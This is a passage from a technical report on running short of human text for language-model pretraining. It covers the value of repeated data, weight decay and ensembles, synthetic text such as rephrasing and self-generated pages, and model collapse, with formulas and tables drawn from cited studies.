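In the second pass, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. How quickly the value fell after that depended on how many tokens the model processed per parameter. At 5 tokens per parameter, the repeats in an eight-pass run were worth nothing or even did harm, while at 300 tokens per parameter they were still worth about 0.65 each. The number of passes at which repeats fall to half the value of new text is roughly

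$$2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

or four to five passes for models trained near the Chinchilla ratio and about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. Many developers overtrain, so their models should tolerate more repetition than compute-optimal ones.

In these runs, how much worse repeated text does than new text at equal compute depends almost entirely on $R\,N/U$, the same quantity as in the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. Of the repeated runs that had a one-pass counterpart on the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than that single pass, an outcome the 2023 formula can't represent.

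Studies have disagreed about whether repetition hurts larger models more. This may be because the penalty depends on $N/U$, which grows with the model if the amount of text is fixed. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens, and the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave each model 2.5 distinct tokens of web text per parameter, which kept $N/U$ constant, the best number stayed near 4 at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

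The same reasoning applies to accidental duplicates, such as a page that a crawler has saved hundreds of times. A developer that plans a single pass through the data will still repeat these pages. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Danny Hernandez and colleagues, in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made the model significantly worse. Chai and Xiong cite a 2023 study in which Fuzhao Xue and colleagues found that repetition harmed larger models more. They also cite a 2026 study in which Jessica Chudnovsky and colleagues replayed a tenth of the training tokens up to 20,000 times, and the damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats.

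In Chai and Xiong's own test, by contrast, repetition did less harm to the larger model. They took half of the training tokens from a subset that each model saw eight times. Compared with new text, this raised the loss by 0.032 bits per byte for a model with 45 million parameters but by only 0.022 for one with 1.2 billion. (Bits per byte is another measure of loss. At four bytes per token, 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.028 in the loss used above.) The duplicates did less harm to the larger model because it had proportionally more text. Duplicates therefore hurt more at scale when a developer's models grow but its text does not, which is the situation that people who predict a data wall have in mind.

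Removing duplicates doesn't always help, though. When Muennighoff and colleagues deleted overlapping documents from their web text and repeated what was left four times, task scores did not improve, although they note that deduplication may reduce memorisation. It also cut the text from 178 billion tokens to 21 billion.

The order and type of the text also matter. When Chai and Xiong showed a model each portion of text several times in a row, instead of once per pass, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, far more than from the other effects here. In another test, they trained separate models with 59 million parameters on 200 million tokens from each of several sources. After 16 passes, the model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte worse than at its best, while the one trained on books had not got worse. The single repetition factor that Villalobos and colleagues use for the whole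 web is therefore a rough average, and a developer would do better to repeat books more often than code.

### Learning more from the same text

Better training settings make a model less prone to overfitting. The simplest is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step, making it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, the constant $P$ fell by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007.

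Strong weight decay makes a model fit even new text less well, so it is a disadvantage when text is plentiful. The fitted value of the best possible loss, $E$, rose from 1.84 to 2.05. Strong weight decay helps only when a developer has a lot of compute relative to text. With 250 million distinct tokens, the strong and usual settings performed about equally well at $3\times10^{18}$ FLOP. With three times that compute, the formula's best configuration reached a perplexity of 20.3 with strong weight decay and 23.1 with the usual amount. The strong setting also allowed six passes over the text instead of two.

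Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of data. With the usual weight decay, they tuned the model size, the number of passes over the data and the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters), and reached a best loss of 3.75. Beyond a certain size, larger models did worse. With up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew, up to the largest they trained, which had 1.4 billion parameters. Extrapolating from these results gives a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

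Kim and colleagues did better with ensembles, in which they trained several models separately on the same text, from different random starting points, and averaged their predictions. One explanation is that each model picks up different patterns in the text. Three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a loss below 3.43, the lowest a single model could reach at any size. Kim and colleagues estimated that infinitely many infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17. Their starting recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

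The 5.17 figure is extrapolated from limits that were themselves extrapolated, and nobody can train the ensemble it describes. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and it performed as well as their starting recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. For their best single model, which used strong weight decay, the multiple was 2.09. The starting recipe already repeats its text as often as is useful, so these gains come on top of those from ordinary repetition.

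The gains take a great deal of compute. If each model in the ensemble made 16 passes, as the general recipe suggests, the five together took

$$6\times(5\times1.4\times10^{9})\times(16\times2\times10^{8})\approx1.3\times10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

If text were plentiful, the same compute would be enough for a compute-optimal run on about 21 billion tokens, 100 times as much text as the ensemble was trained on. A developer would train an ensemble like this only if it could not get the extra text.

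An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, since every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of an existing one. They generated text with eight models and trained a single model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size and 3.32 for the ensemble. The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth of the compute to run.

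Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the advantage stayed about the same. This is encouraging evidence that the advantage would hold with more text, but the experiments covered only an eightfold range.

They also report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency from an experiment on mathematics, far above 3.75, but this figure overstates the gain from ensembling. They continued training an existing model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. On the 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes alone had raised a single model from 30.6% to 35.8%, but the large run used another team's settings and did not get the same tuning.

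Another approach changes what the model learns to predict. The models described so far are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model typically learns to restore randomly hidden tokens. Each pass hides different tokens, so a repeated sentence gives the model a new prediction task. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies the effective-data formula to both types of model and argues that diffusion models perform better when text is scarce. Lovelace and colleagues cite separate work by Jinjie Ni and colleagues (2025), who also found that a model's tolerance for repetition depends on its training objective.

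The idea is plausible, but the size of diffusion's advantage depends on which autoregressive model it is compared with. Strong weight decay alone made the autoregressive models of Kim and colleagues about twice as data-efficient, so an autoregressive model with the usual weight decay is a weak baseline. The formula also can't represent a rising loss, so it would make an autoregressive model that overfits look better than it is, and a fair comparison needs measured losses.

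Standard autoregressive models can also get some variety from repeated text, which may give them part of the benefit of diffusion. Chai and Xiong split the same text into tokens differently on each pass. After 16 passes, the loss was 0.154 bits per byte lower than with ordinary repetition, but with four passes or fewer the method made results slightly worse. Having another model rephrase the text varies it more thoroughly.

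### From small models to the largest runs

None of these studies trained anything close to a frontier model. The largest model in the 2023 work had about 9 billion parameters, and the later studies mostly stayed below 2 billion. People often quote "four epochs are as good as new data" as a general fact, and some apply it to the largest training runs without mentioning the difference in scale.

The fitted constants vary a lot even between small studies. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the effective-data formula to their own runs, $R^*$ was about 8 instead of 15, so unlimited repetition would be worth only as much as having 9 times the unique text. When they fitted it to the published 2023 runs, including some that the original team had left out, $R^*$ was about 24. The overfitting constant $P$ was eight times as large on their own runs as on the 2023 runs.

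Those differences become decisive at large scale. Villalobos and colleagues expected a run with 20 trillion parameters to use up the stock of text. The table compares four passes with one for that run, assuming 80 trillion distinct tokens. It uses the simplest penalty formula with both sets of coefficients that Lovelace and colleagues fitted.

| Source of the coefficients | Change from seeing more tokens | Change from overfitting | Net change in loss |
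|---|---|---|---|
| Runs by Lovelace and colleagues | −0.003 | +0.017 | +0.015 |
| Runs by Muennighoff and colleagues | −0.009 | +0.002 | −0.007 |

(The first row does not add up exactly because of rounding.) Repetition makes the model worse with one set of coefficients and better with the other. Neither result is a forecast, because the run's model has 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest model behind the first row and more than 2,000 times as many as the largest behind the second. The first row is probably too pessimistic, since a developer would stop earlier or use stronger weight decay. But we can't tell from such small experiments even whether four passes would help or hurt.

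The extrapolation is even harder for modern architectures that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For DeepSeek's largest V4 model, the predicted penalty differs by a factor of 33 depending on whether $N$ counts all the parameters or only those used for each token.

How well repetition and data-efficient training work makes a moderate difference to when developers run out of text. If repetition were worthless at the largest scale, the effective stock would shrink to the 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens, and text would run out about a year and a half earlier. If the 3.75-fold gain from the best ensemble carried over, it would run out about a year and a half later. Either shift is smaller than the published interval, which runs from 2026 to 2032.

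But even a twofold gain could require a very large amount of compute. The single model that achieved it had 7 parameters for every distinct token and made 8 passes over the data. If that ratio had to stay the same, a developer with 15 trillion tokens would need a model with 105 trillion parameters and about $8\times10^{28}$ FLOP, more than Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training run in 2028 to use.

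## Judging what synthetic text adds

A developer that runs short of human text can have a model write more, as Upstage did for nearly a quarter of Solar Open's training tokens. Producing enough tokens is relatively easy. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated 486 billion tokens at the AI company Hugging Face in about 14,700 GPU-hours. In about four days at that rate, 10,000 GPUs could write as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4 was trained on. How far synthetic text eases the data wall depends on how much new human text it can replace.

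### How developers make synthetic text

An existing language model, called the generator, turns human text or a prompt into new text. Software removes bad outputs, and the developer mixes the rest with human text for pretraining. The methods differ mainly in what input the generator receives.

In rephrasing, the generator rewrites an existing document in another style or format. The method goes back to *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), in which Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages in styles such as Wikipedia's. They suggested mixing equal amounts of rewritten and original text.

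Textbook-style generation starts from much less source text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested a version of it in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Their generator received keywords from Common Crawl and wrote chapters of about 450 tokens, often with exercises. It had no source document to copy facts from, so the facts came from what it had learned in its own training.

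Other methods expand a small corpus into many connected passages. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, combined up to 32 rewrites of a page with the original in one long document. In another version, they cut the page into pieces and had the generator explain how each piece leads to the next. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, worked across documents, extracting concepts from about 520,000 mathematical web pages. They linked concepts that appear on the same page and had a generator write questions that combine linked concepts.

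To see what rephrasing does to one document, take an invented blog post:

> HOME > BLOG > BREAD. Fed my starter at 8 this morning and it had doubled by 2 pm! Kitchen was 24 °C. Last winter at 18 °C it took twelve hours. SUBSCRIBE

Niklaus and colleagues used four formats, with instructions such as "Rewrite the document as a comprehensive FAQ". A generator might produce these versions:

| Format | Possible output |
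|---|---|
| FAQ | How long does a sourdough starter take to double? About 6 hours at 24 °C and 12 hours at 18 °C. |
| Table | 18 °C: 12 hours. 24 °C: 6 hours. Question: at which temperature did the starter double sooner? Answer: 24 °C. |
| Maths problem | A starter takes 12 hours to double at 18 °C. When should a baker feed it to use it at 7 am? Answer: 7 pm the evening before. |
| Tutorial | 1. Feed the starter. 2. Leave it for 6 hours at 24 °C, or 12 hours at 18 °C. 3. Use it once it has doubled. |

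The menu text is gone. The six-hour figure is new, but it follows from the two times in the post. The FAQ also turns one baker's experience into a general rule, which may be false. If the generator had added that yeast works faster in warm conditions, that fact would have come from its own training. A filter could catch a missing answer or a garbled table fairly easily, but a false generalisation would be harder to catch.

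Several developers of open models and datasets say that they use synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues report that the team behind NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset rephrased two trillion tokens. Kim and colleagues list Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 among the releases that used synthetic text. Microsoft's phi models relied on the textbook style. Kang and colleagues report that the Phi-4 team credited this style with better reasoning when training budgets are large, but acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts. These disclosures show that developers find synthetic text useful, but measuring how much human text it replaced takes controlled experiments.

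### What controlled experiments found

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters generated the synthetic text. With large data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than on web text, and training only on textbook-style text gave a notably higher loss. Even a mixture with one-third textbook-style text overtook web text alone only after about 20 billion tokens.

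The 5- to 10-fold speed-up is a gain over unfiltered Common Crawl. A developer would filter its web text first, and the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already assumes such filtering. Multiplying that estimate by 5 or 10 would count some of the benefit of cleaning twice. Kang and colleagues also had plenty of human text and did not count the compute used by the generator. Their result is good evidence that rephrasing can speed up training on messy text, but weaker evidence about what to do when good text runs out.

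Niklaus and colleagues used a tougher baseline, the filtered web dataset DCLM. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half rephrased text and half human-written text, and averaged scores over 12 benchmarks.

| Training text | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.31 | 15.20 |
| Tables | 14.83 | 13.74 |
| FAQs | 14.45 | 13.12 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 | 12.32 |
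| DCLM (all human) | 13.77 | 13.77 |

All four mixtures beat DCLM, but of the four all-synthetic runs, only the maths problems clearly beat it. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.14 even with half human text, so better prose was not enough.

The result most relevant to a shortage comes from rewriting low-quality pages that a developer would normally throw away. A model trained only on high-quality web text scored 11.82, and replacing half of that text with the rewritten pages raised the score to 12.99. If this holds at scale, rephrasing can recover some of the text that the 300 trillion estimate leaves out.

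### The best share of synthetic text

Kang and colleagues found the lowest loss with about 30% rephrased text, while Niklaus and colleagues found the highest benchmark scores with 60% to 80%. The two teams used different prompts, baselines and metrics, which may explain much of the gap.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, examined the question with a scaling law that charges for writing the text. If $s$ is the share of training tokens that are rewrites and $N_r$ is the number of parameters in the generator, total compute is

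$$C = 6ND + 4N_r\,sD$$

The generator spends about $2N_r$ operations on each token it reads and another $2N_r$ on each token it writes. In the loss formula, the Chinchilla terms for model size and data stay, but the loss that scaling can't remove now depends on the mixture. With the symbols slightly rearranged, it is

$$E(s) = E_0 - \lambda_h \ln\left[(1-s) + \rho_h s\right] - \lambda_r \ln\left[s + \rho_r(1-s)\right]$$

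The first bracket is the share of human text plus the share of rewrites, discounted by $\rho_h$ for how well they can replace human text. The second is the share of rewrites plus a similarly discounted share of human text. When a test depends mostly on what models learn from human text, $\lambda_h$ is large and a small share of rewrites works best. The best share is higher when the test depends on what models learn from rewrites, which makes $\lambda_r$ large.

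They fitted the formula to small runs, using rewrites by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. On Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts text from 16 sources, the best share rose from under 10% at $3\times10^{18}$ FLOP to 32% at $10^{22}$ FLOP. No single share is best for a model that has to handle several kinds of task. The formula puts the eventual best share at 32% for Paloma and 77% for question answering. For maths and code, the formula's best share reaches 100% within the range of the small runs.

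Rewrites become a better deal as models grow because the generator can stay small. For the largest model, with 22 billion parameters, writing the text took only about 1.6% as much compute as training on it:

$$\frac{4\times1.7\times0.32}{6\times22}\approx 0.016$$

If the generator had been as large as the trained model, the same share would have added about 21%.

The formula predicted the 22-billion-parameter model's loss to within 1.1%, although that model's training run used 33 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the formula. At equal training compute, training data with 32% rewrites gave 0.983 bits per byte on Paloma, compared with 1.061 for human text alone. About a third of that improvement came from one source, a collection of code in 100 programming languages. On Wikipedia text, the improvement was only 0.010 bits per byte.

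Roberts and colleagues also stress that this model predicted text better than its generator on 10 of the 16 sources, with a tenth of the generator's training compute. This shows that a model trained on synthetic text can outperform the model that generated it. But in the same results, the model trained without rewrites beat the generator on 6 sources, so the rewrites account for only 4 of the 10.

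### The information objection

Can a model teach another model anything that was not already in its own training data? Let $W$ be the facts about the world, $X$ the human text, and $Y$ the output of a generator trained only on $X$. A theorem called the data-processing inequality says that

$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Synthetic text can't contain more information about the world than the human text behind it. However often a generator rewrites the bread post, nobody will learn from it how that starter behaves at 30 °C.

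The theorem limits what a perfect learner could get from the text, and real training gets much less. The ensembles that Kim and colleagues trained in 2025 learned more from the same text, so the text already contained the extra information. Synthetic text can therefore help without contradicting the theorem, if it gets more of that information into the model. Its supporters give four reasons it might help, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

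**A stronger teacher passes on what it has learned.** This clearly happens, and the theorem doesn't rule it out, because the teacher saw text that the student never did. When Roberts and colleagues trained on rewrites alone instead of human text alone, loss fell from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte on maths and from 1.04 to 0.53 on code. SmolLM2, which wrote the rewrites, had trained on specialised maths and code datasets, while the human text was general educational web pages. The student was probably learning maths and code from SmolLM2 through the rewrites.

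**Rewriting makes the same knowledge easier to learn.** Computer-vision researchers have long trained models on blurred or otherwise altered copies of photographs, which improve the models without adding information about the subject. Rephrasing text may help in a similar way. Niklaus and colleagues found little further benefit from generators larger than about 1 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found that Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was no better a generator than the version with 8 billion. If rephrasing worked mainly by transferring the generator's knowledge, a much larger generator should have helped more.

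This argument is weaker than it looks, though, because even a small generator can have trained on far more text than the student, and so have learned a lot that the student hasn't. SmolLM2 trained on 11 trillion tokens, about 500 times as many as each student in the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues.

**Filtering can add information** if the filter has access to something the generator lacks. A person who checks a fact or a program that runs code provides new evidence about which outputs are right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on this. But a filter that keeps one draft out of eight adds at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits with each choice, and a filter trained on the same text as the generator has no outside evidence to add. Pretraining studies offer little direct support for this claim about filtering. Qin and colleagues didn't check the answers in their synthetic maths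 data, and the data still improved their models.

**Extra compute makes explicit what existing text implies.** A model may learn that 8 am to 2 pm is six hours more easily from text that includes the answer than from text that gives only the two times. This is the most interesting possibility for the data wall, because it could work without a teacher model. Testing it requires a generator that has seen no more human text than the student.

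### Distillation and self-improvement

Training on text from a stronger model is a form of distillation. It can make a small model much better for little money and help a developer catch up. It can't advance the frontier by itself, because the company with the best model has no better one to copy. For the data wall, experiments whose only source is the model's own training data matter more.

Kim and colleagues published results in 2026 that do not meet this test. They trained a student model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of human text and on rewrites of that text. The rewrites came from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained on far more text. Using 32 rewrites of each page lowered the student's loss from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as having 1.48 times the human text. Joining the rewrites into long documents raised this to 1.64 times, and inserting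 explanations between parts of the page raised it to 1.80 times.

The baseline was strong, since they had tuned its weight decay and number of passes. But the return on each synthetic token was low. With 164,000 pages and an average of 708 tokens per rewrite, the generator wrote about

$$164{,}000\times32\times708\approx 3.7\ \text{billion tokens}$$

to do the work of 96 million new human ones. Each synthetic token was worth about a fortieth of a human token. The inserted explanations did better, at about a fourteenth.

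Kim and colleagues give reasons to think that the gains don't all come from distillation. The gains grew when the student had five times as many parameters, even though this made it closer in size to the generator. The researchers also cite an experiment by Suhas Kotha and colleagues in which Llama 3.1 improved on a factual task by training on its own rewrites. Both results are encouraging, but neither experiment started from scratch with a fixed supply of text.

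In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of web pages. They then found pairs of related pages in the set and trained the model to write the second page of a pair when given the first. They used this model to write one new page for each of many pages in the original set, then trained a new model from scratch on the old and new pages together.

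The idea is that ordinary pretraining treats each page separately and misses what related pages have in common. If two pages $d_1$ and $d_2$ come from a shared concept $c$, then

$$P(d_2\mid d_1)=\int P(d_2\mid c)\,P(c\mid d_1)\,dc$$

To write the second page, the generator must in effect infer the concept behind the first and express it in a new way. For example, the first page could be a research paper and the second a program that implements its method.

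Yang and colleagues compared this method with 20 passes over the same human text, and with an "oracle" that had much more human text. The table shows changes from the repeated-text run. Lower perplexity is better.

| | 10 billion distinct tokens: synthetic | 10 billion: oracle | 50 billion distinct tokens: synthetic | 50 billion: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering accuracy (points) | +2.32 | +5.54 | +0.84 | +1.73 |
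| Perplexity on web text | −0.53 | −1.02 | −0.02 | −0.12 |

On question answering, the method provided 42% of the oracle's gain in the smaller experiment and 48% in the larger one. On web text, its share fell from about half to about a sixth. The larger oracle had 482 billion distinct tokens, so it had about 10 times the human text instead of 20. If results improve with the logarithm of the amount of distinct text, the synthetic pages in the larger experiment were worth having about 3 times the text for answering questions but only 1.5 times for predicting web pages. (These are rough conversions from small differences.)

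The comparison also favours the synthetic method in two ways. Yang and colleagues matched the number of tokens in the final training run, but the synthetic method used additional compute to train the generator and write 75 or 125 billion tokens. They used the same training settings throughout, although stronger weight decay might have helped the model trained on the same text 20 times.

An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the generated pages in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real pages. In one example, the original post about San Diego coffeehouses complained about the baristas at Café Lestat, but a generated version called the café a stand-out and its baristas amazing. That version may still help a model learn how people write about coffee, but it is a bad source of information about the café.

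Roberts and colleagues provide the best test of self-improvement so far. They fixed the human text at 5 billion tokens and trained a generator, the same size as the final model, on one pass over that text. The generator needed some help following instructions, so they also trained it on 1,000 pages that a much stronger model, GLM-5.2, had rewritten. These rewrites came to only 7 million tokens, too few to pass on much knowledge.

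At every model size up to 3 billion parameters, adding the model-written text gave a lower loss than any number of passes over the human text alone. Training on the human text alone stopped before the model overfitted, and the compute budget for the synthetic run included generating the rewrites. It didn't include training the generator, which would have added a third to the smallest budget but only 4% to the largest.

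For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. At that budget, the model trained on the human text about five times and on roughly 12 rewritten versions of each page. So synthetic text added to what repetition could achieve but did not replace it.

Self-generated text appears to work better when it starts from real documents. Kim and colleagues also tested self-distillation, in which a model writes without a source page and a new model of the same design trains on the output. This improved a single model. But an ensemble of such models had an estimated limit of 3.32, no better than the 3.31 for ordinary ensembles, so the synthetic text seems to have provided only what ensembling already could.

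*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a more recent method that also changes the generator as training goes on. The researchers pretrain a model until it stops improving, then retrain the generator to write text that helps that particular model. They reward the generator for writing well, staying faithful to the source page and covering what the model has yet to learn. This is a sensible way to avoid repeatedly generating the same easy text, though the generator still starts from the same limited supply of human text.

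Self-generated text can therefore probably help at the frontier, but the measured gains are modest. If a 1.8-fold gain carried over to the largest runs, text would last about eight months longer at the old growth in demand of 2.4-fold a year. A threefold gain would add about 15 months. Gains would remove the limit altogether only if they kept growing with each generation of models, which nobody has shown. Repeated training on model output may also degrade models, a problem known as model collapse.

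### Questions to ask of a synthetic-data claim

Anyone who claims that synthetic data solves the shortage should name the generator and what it trained on, because size alone is a poor guide to how useful a generator's text will be. Niklaus and colleagues compared SmolLM2 and Qwen 3 models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. In a sample of maths problems, every Qwen 3 output had a complete solution, compared with 68% of SmolLM2's, yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Qwen 3's outputs were too alike, and in a larger check 7,619 of 10,000 began with the same word. SmolLM2 had also been trained specifically on rewriting tasks, a detail that a developer using the method with another generator might miss.

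The choice of baseline can account for most of a reported gain. According to Yang and colleagues, DatologyAI, which sells data curation to model developers, has reported synthetic text as much as 7 times as effective as real text. Maini, who led *Rephrasing the Web*, also led the DatologyAI work. The company's commercial interest is a reason to check what real text it used as the baseline, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

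For a scarce language or subject, repeated human text mixed with other material is a strong baseline for judging synthetic text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models with up to 805 million parameters on scarce text, such as German, mixed with plentiful text, such as English. The best results came from repeating the scarce text as many as 15 to 20 times, so a synthetic method that only beats four passes over a small German corpus has beaten a weak baseline. Using slightly worse human text can also work better than repetition. In one test, training on the top 10% of web pages without the best 1% gave a loss of 2.33, while repeating that best 1% gave a higher loss of 2.80.

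For the data wall, the fairest comparison gives both sides the same human text and the same total compute, including the generator's, and lets each side use its best settings. Matching only the number of training tokens can leave out the compute used to write the synthetic text, and even when total compute is matched, one side may have had more human text.

Small experiments can overstate or understate what synthetic data adds. Qin and colleagues report that gains from synthetic maths data level off near 300 billion tokens, but their largest dataset had only 4.5 billion. They fine-tuned existing models on questions and answers generated by much larger models, so the figure is weak evidence about pretraining. Their extrapolation also implausibly predicts that a model with 3 billion parameters would overtake one with 8 billion, scoring 84.4% against 83.2% on a maths benchmark at 4 trillion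 tokens. Roberts and colleagues cite a different 2026 study, also led by a researcher named Qin, which projected that paraphrasing would stop helping models above 7 billion parameters, but their own 22-billion-parameter model still benefited. The largest runs in any of these studies took only 1 to 2 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek-V4's pretraining took at least 500 times as much.

Finally, an average score can hide a decline in particular abilities. In the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, models trained partly on rewritten tables scored 18.7 points higher than DCLM on a reading-comprehension benchmark. Each table came with a question and answer, so some of this gain may reflect practice with the test's format. The same models did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scoring 7.66 to DCLM's 9.25. A developer that needs a broadly capable model should also ask for results on ordinary human text,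 where the gains have usually been smaller.

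## Telling when training on model output does harm

Most of the experiments with synthetic text covered a single round, in which a generator wrote text and a new model trained on it. If each new model then writes the training text for the next, small errors can build up. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety model collapse, and some people cite it as proof that synthetic text can't get developers past the data wall. Its severity depends mostly on how much human text stays in the training data.

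### A bell curve that shrinks

The simplest case doesn't involve language at all. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and estimate its mean and variance. Then draw 100 new numbers from the estimated curve, throw away the old ones and estimate again. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Any sample lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too low on average. With $n$ numbers in each round, the expected variance after $t$ rounds is

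$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \sigma_0^2\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^t$$

For 100 numbers and 100 rounds, this is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so about 37% of the variance remains. The mean also drifts, because later rounds don't correct a bad estimate. After 100 rounds, it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the bias, but the curve still collapses. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that if the sample size is fixed, a product of random factors like these stays at 1 on average but goes to zero in practically every run. The average stays at 1 because the variance grows very large in a few runs. Larger samples slow the loss, and if the sample size doubles every round, some variance survives permanently.

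Rare cases disappear first. When the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value and the mean hasn't moved, the range that used to hold the middle 68% of numbers holds 90%. A number more than three of the original standard deviations from the mean now turns up about once in 1.4 million draws, down from about once in 370.

The same happens to facts in text. Suppose a fact appears in 1% of documents and the next model is trained on a random sample of 100. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 37%, compared with about 1 in 38,000 for a fact in 10% of documents. A model that only copied frequencies could never recover a fact once it was missing from a sample. Real language models give some probability to text that wasn't in their training data, so they lose rare facts more gradually. But developers often set them to generate only fairly likely text, which removes rare material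 faster.

### The Nature experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the idea on language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta had pretrained, on a set of Wikipedia articles, wikitext2. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next generation on these continuations, and the published samples run to the ninth generation.

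Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose again. Shumailov and colleagues give the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise of 20 to 28 points or a rise from 20 to 28. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read the chart in an earlier version of the Shumailov paper as showing that perplexity rose, then partly recovered, settling 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, but these models also made ten passes over the data instead of five.

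The samples deteriorated much more than these numbers suggest. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but they also made errors that the first model would almost never have made. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity doubled.

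This is good evidence that collapse can happen in language models, but the setup is far from how companies pretrain. The researchers fine-tuned a tiny model and generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation and so removes variety by design. In the first setting, each generation's text also completely replaced the previous generation's.

### Adding to the old text instead of replacing it

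Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers keep the old text and add the new text to it. They tested this on language models and other generative models, then used linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly, to explain the results. In the regression case, a model learns to predict a number from $d$ inputs, using $T$ real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. It then produces $T$ new answers with its fitted rule, plus fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. After $n$ rounds, the expected error on real data is

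$$\text{replace: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

When data accumulates, round $i$ supplies a fraction $1/i$ of the examples, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The researchers also considered an intermediate case in which each model trains only on the newest synthetic data but gets more of it every round. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

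| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.64 |

Keeping the old data prevents runaway error, but adding synthetic data still doesn't improve the model in this setup. After ten rounds, the model is trained on ten times as many examples as the first model, yet its error is 55% higher. Ten times as many real examples would have cut the error to about a tenth. The lack of improvement matters as much for the data wall as the bound on error does, because a developer short of text needs more data that improves the model.

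Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested language models by pretraining models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. Loss on held-out stories rose when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. Models trained on the growing collection also got more training steps, but size alone doesn't explain the difference, since models trained on equally large, fully synthetic sets still got worse, though more slowly.

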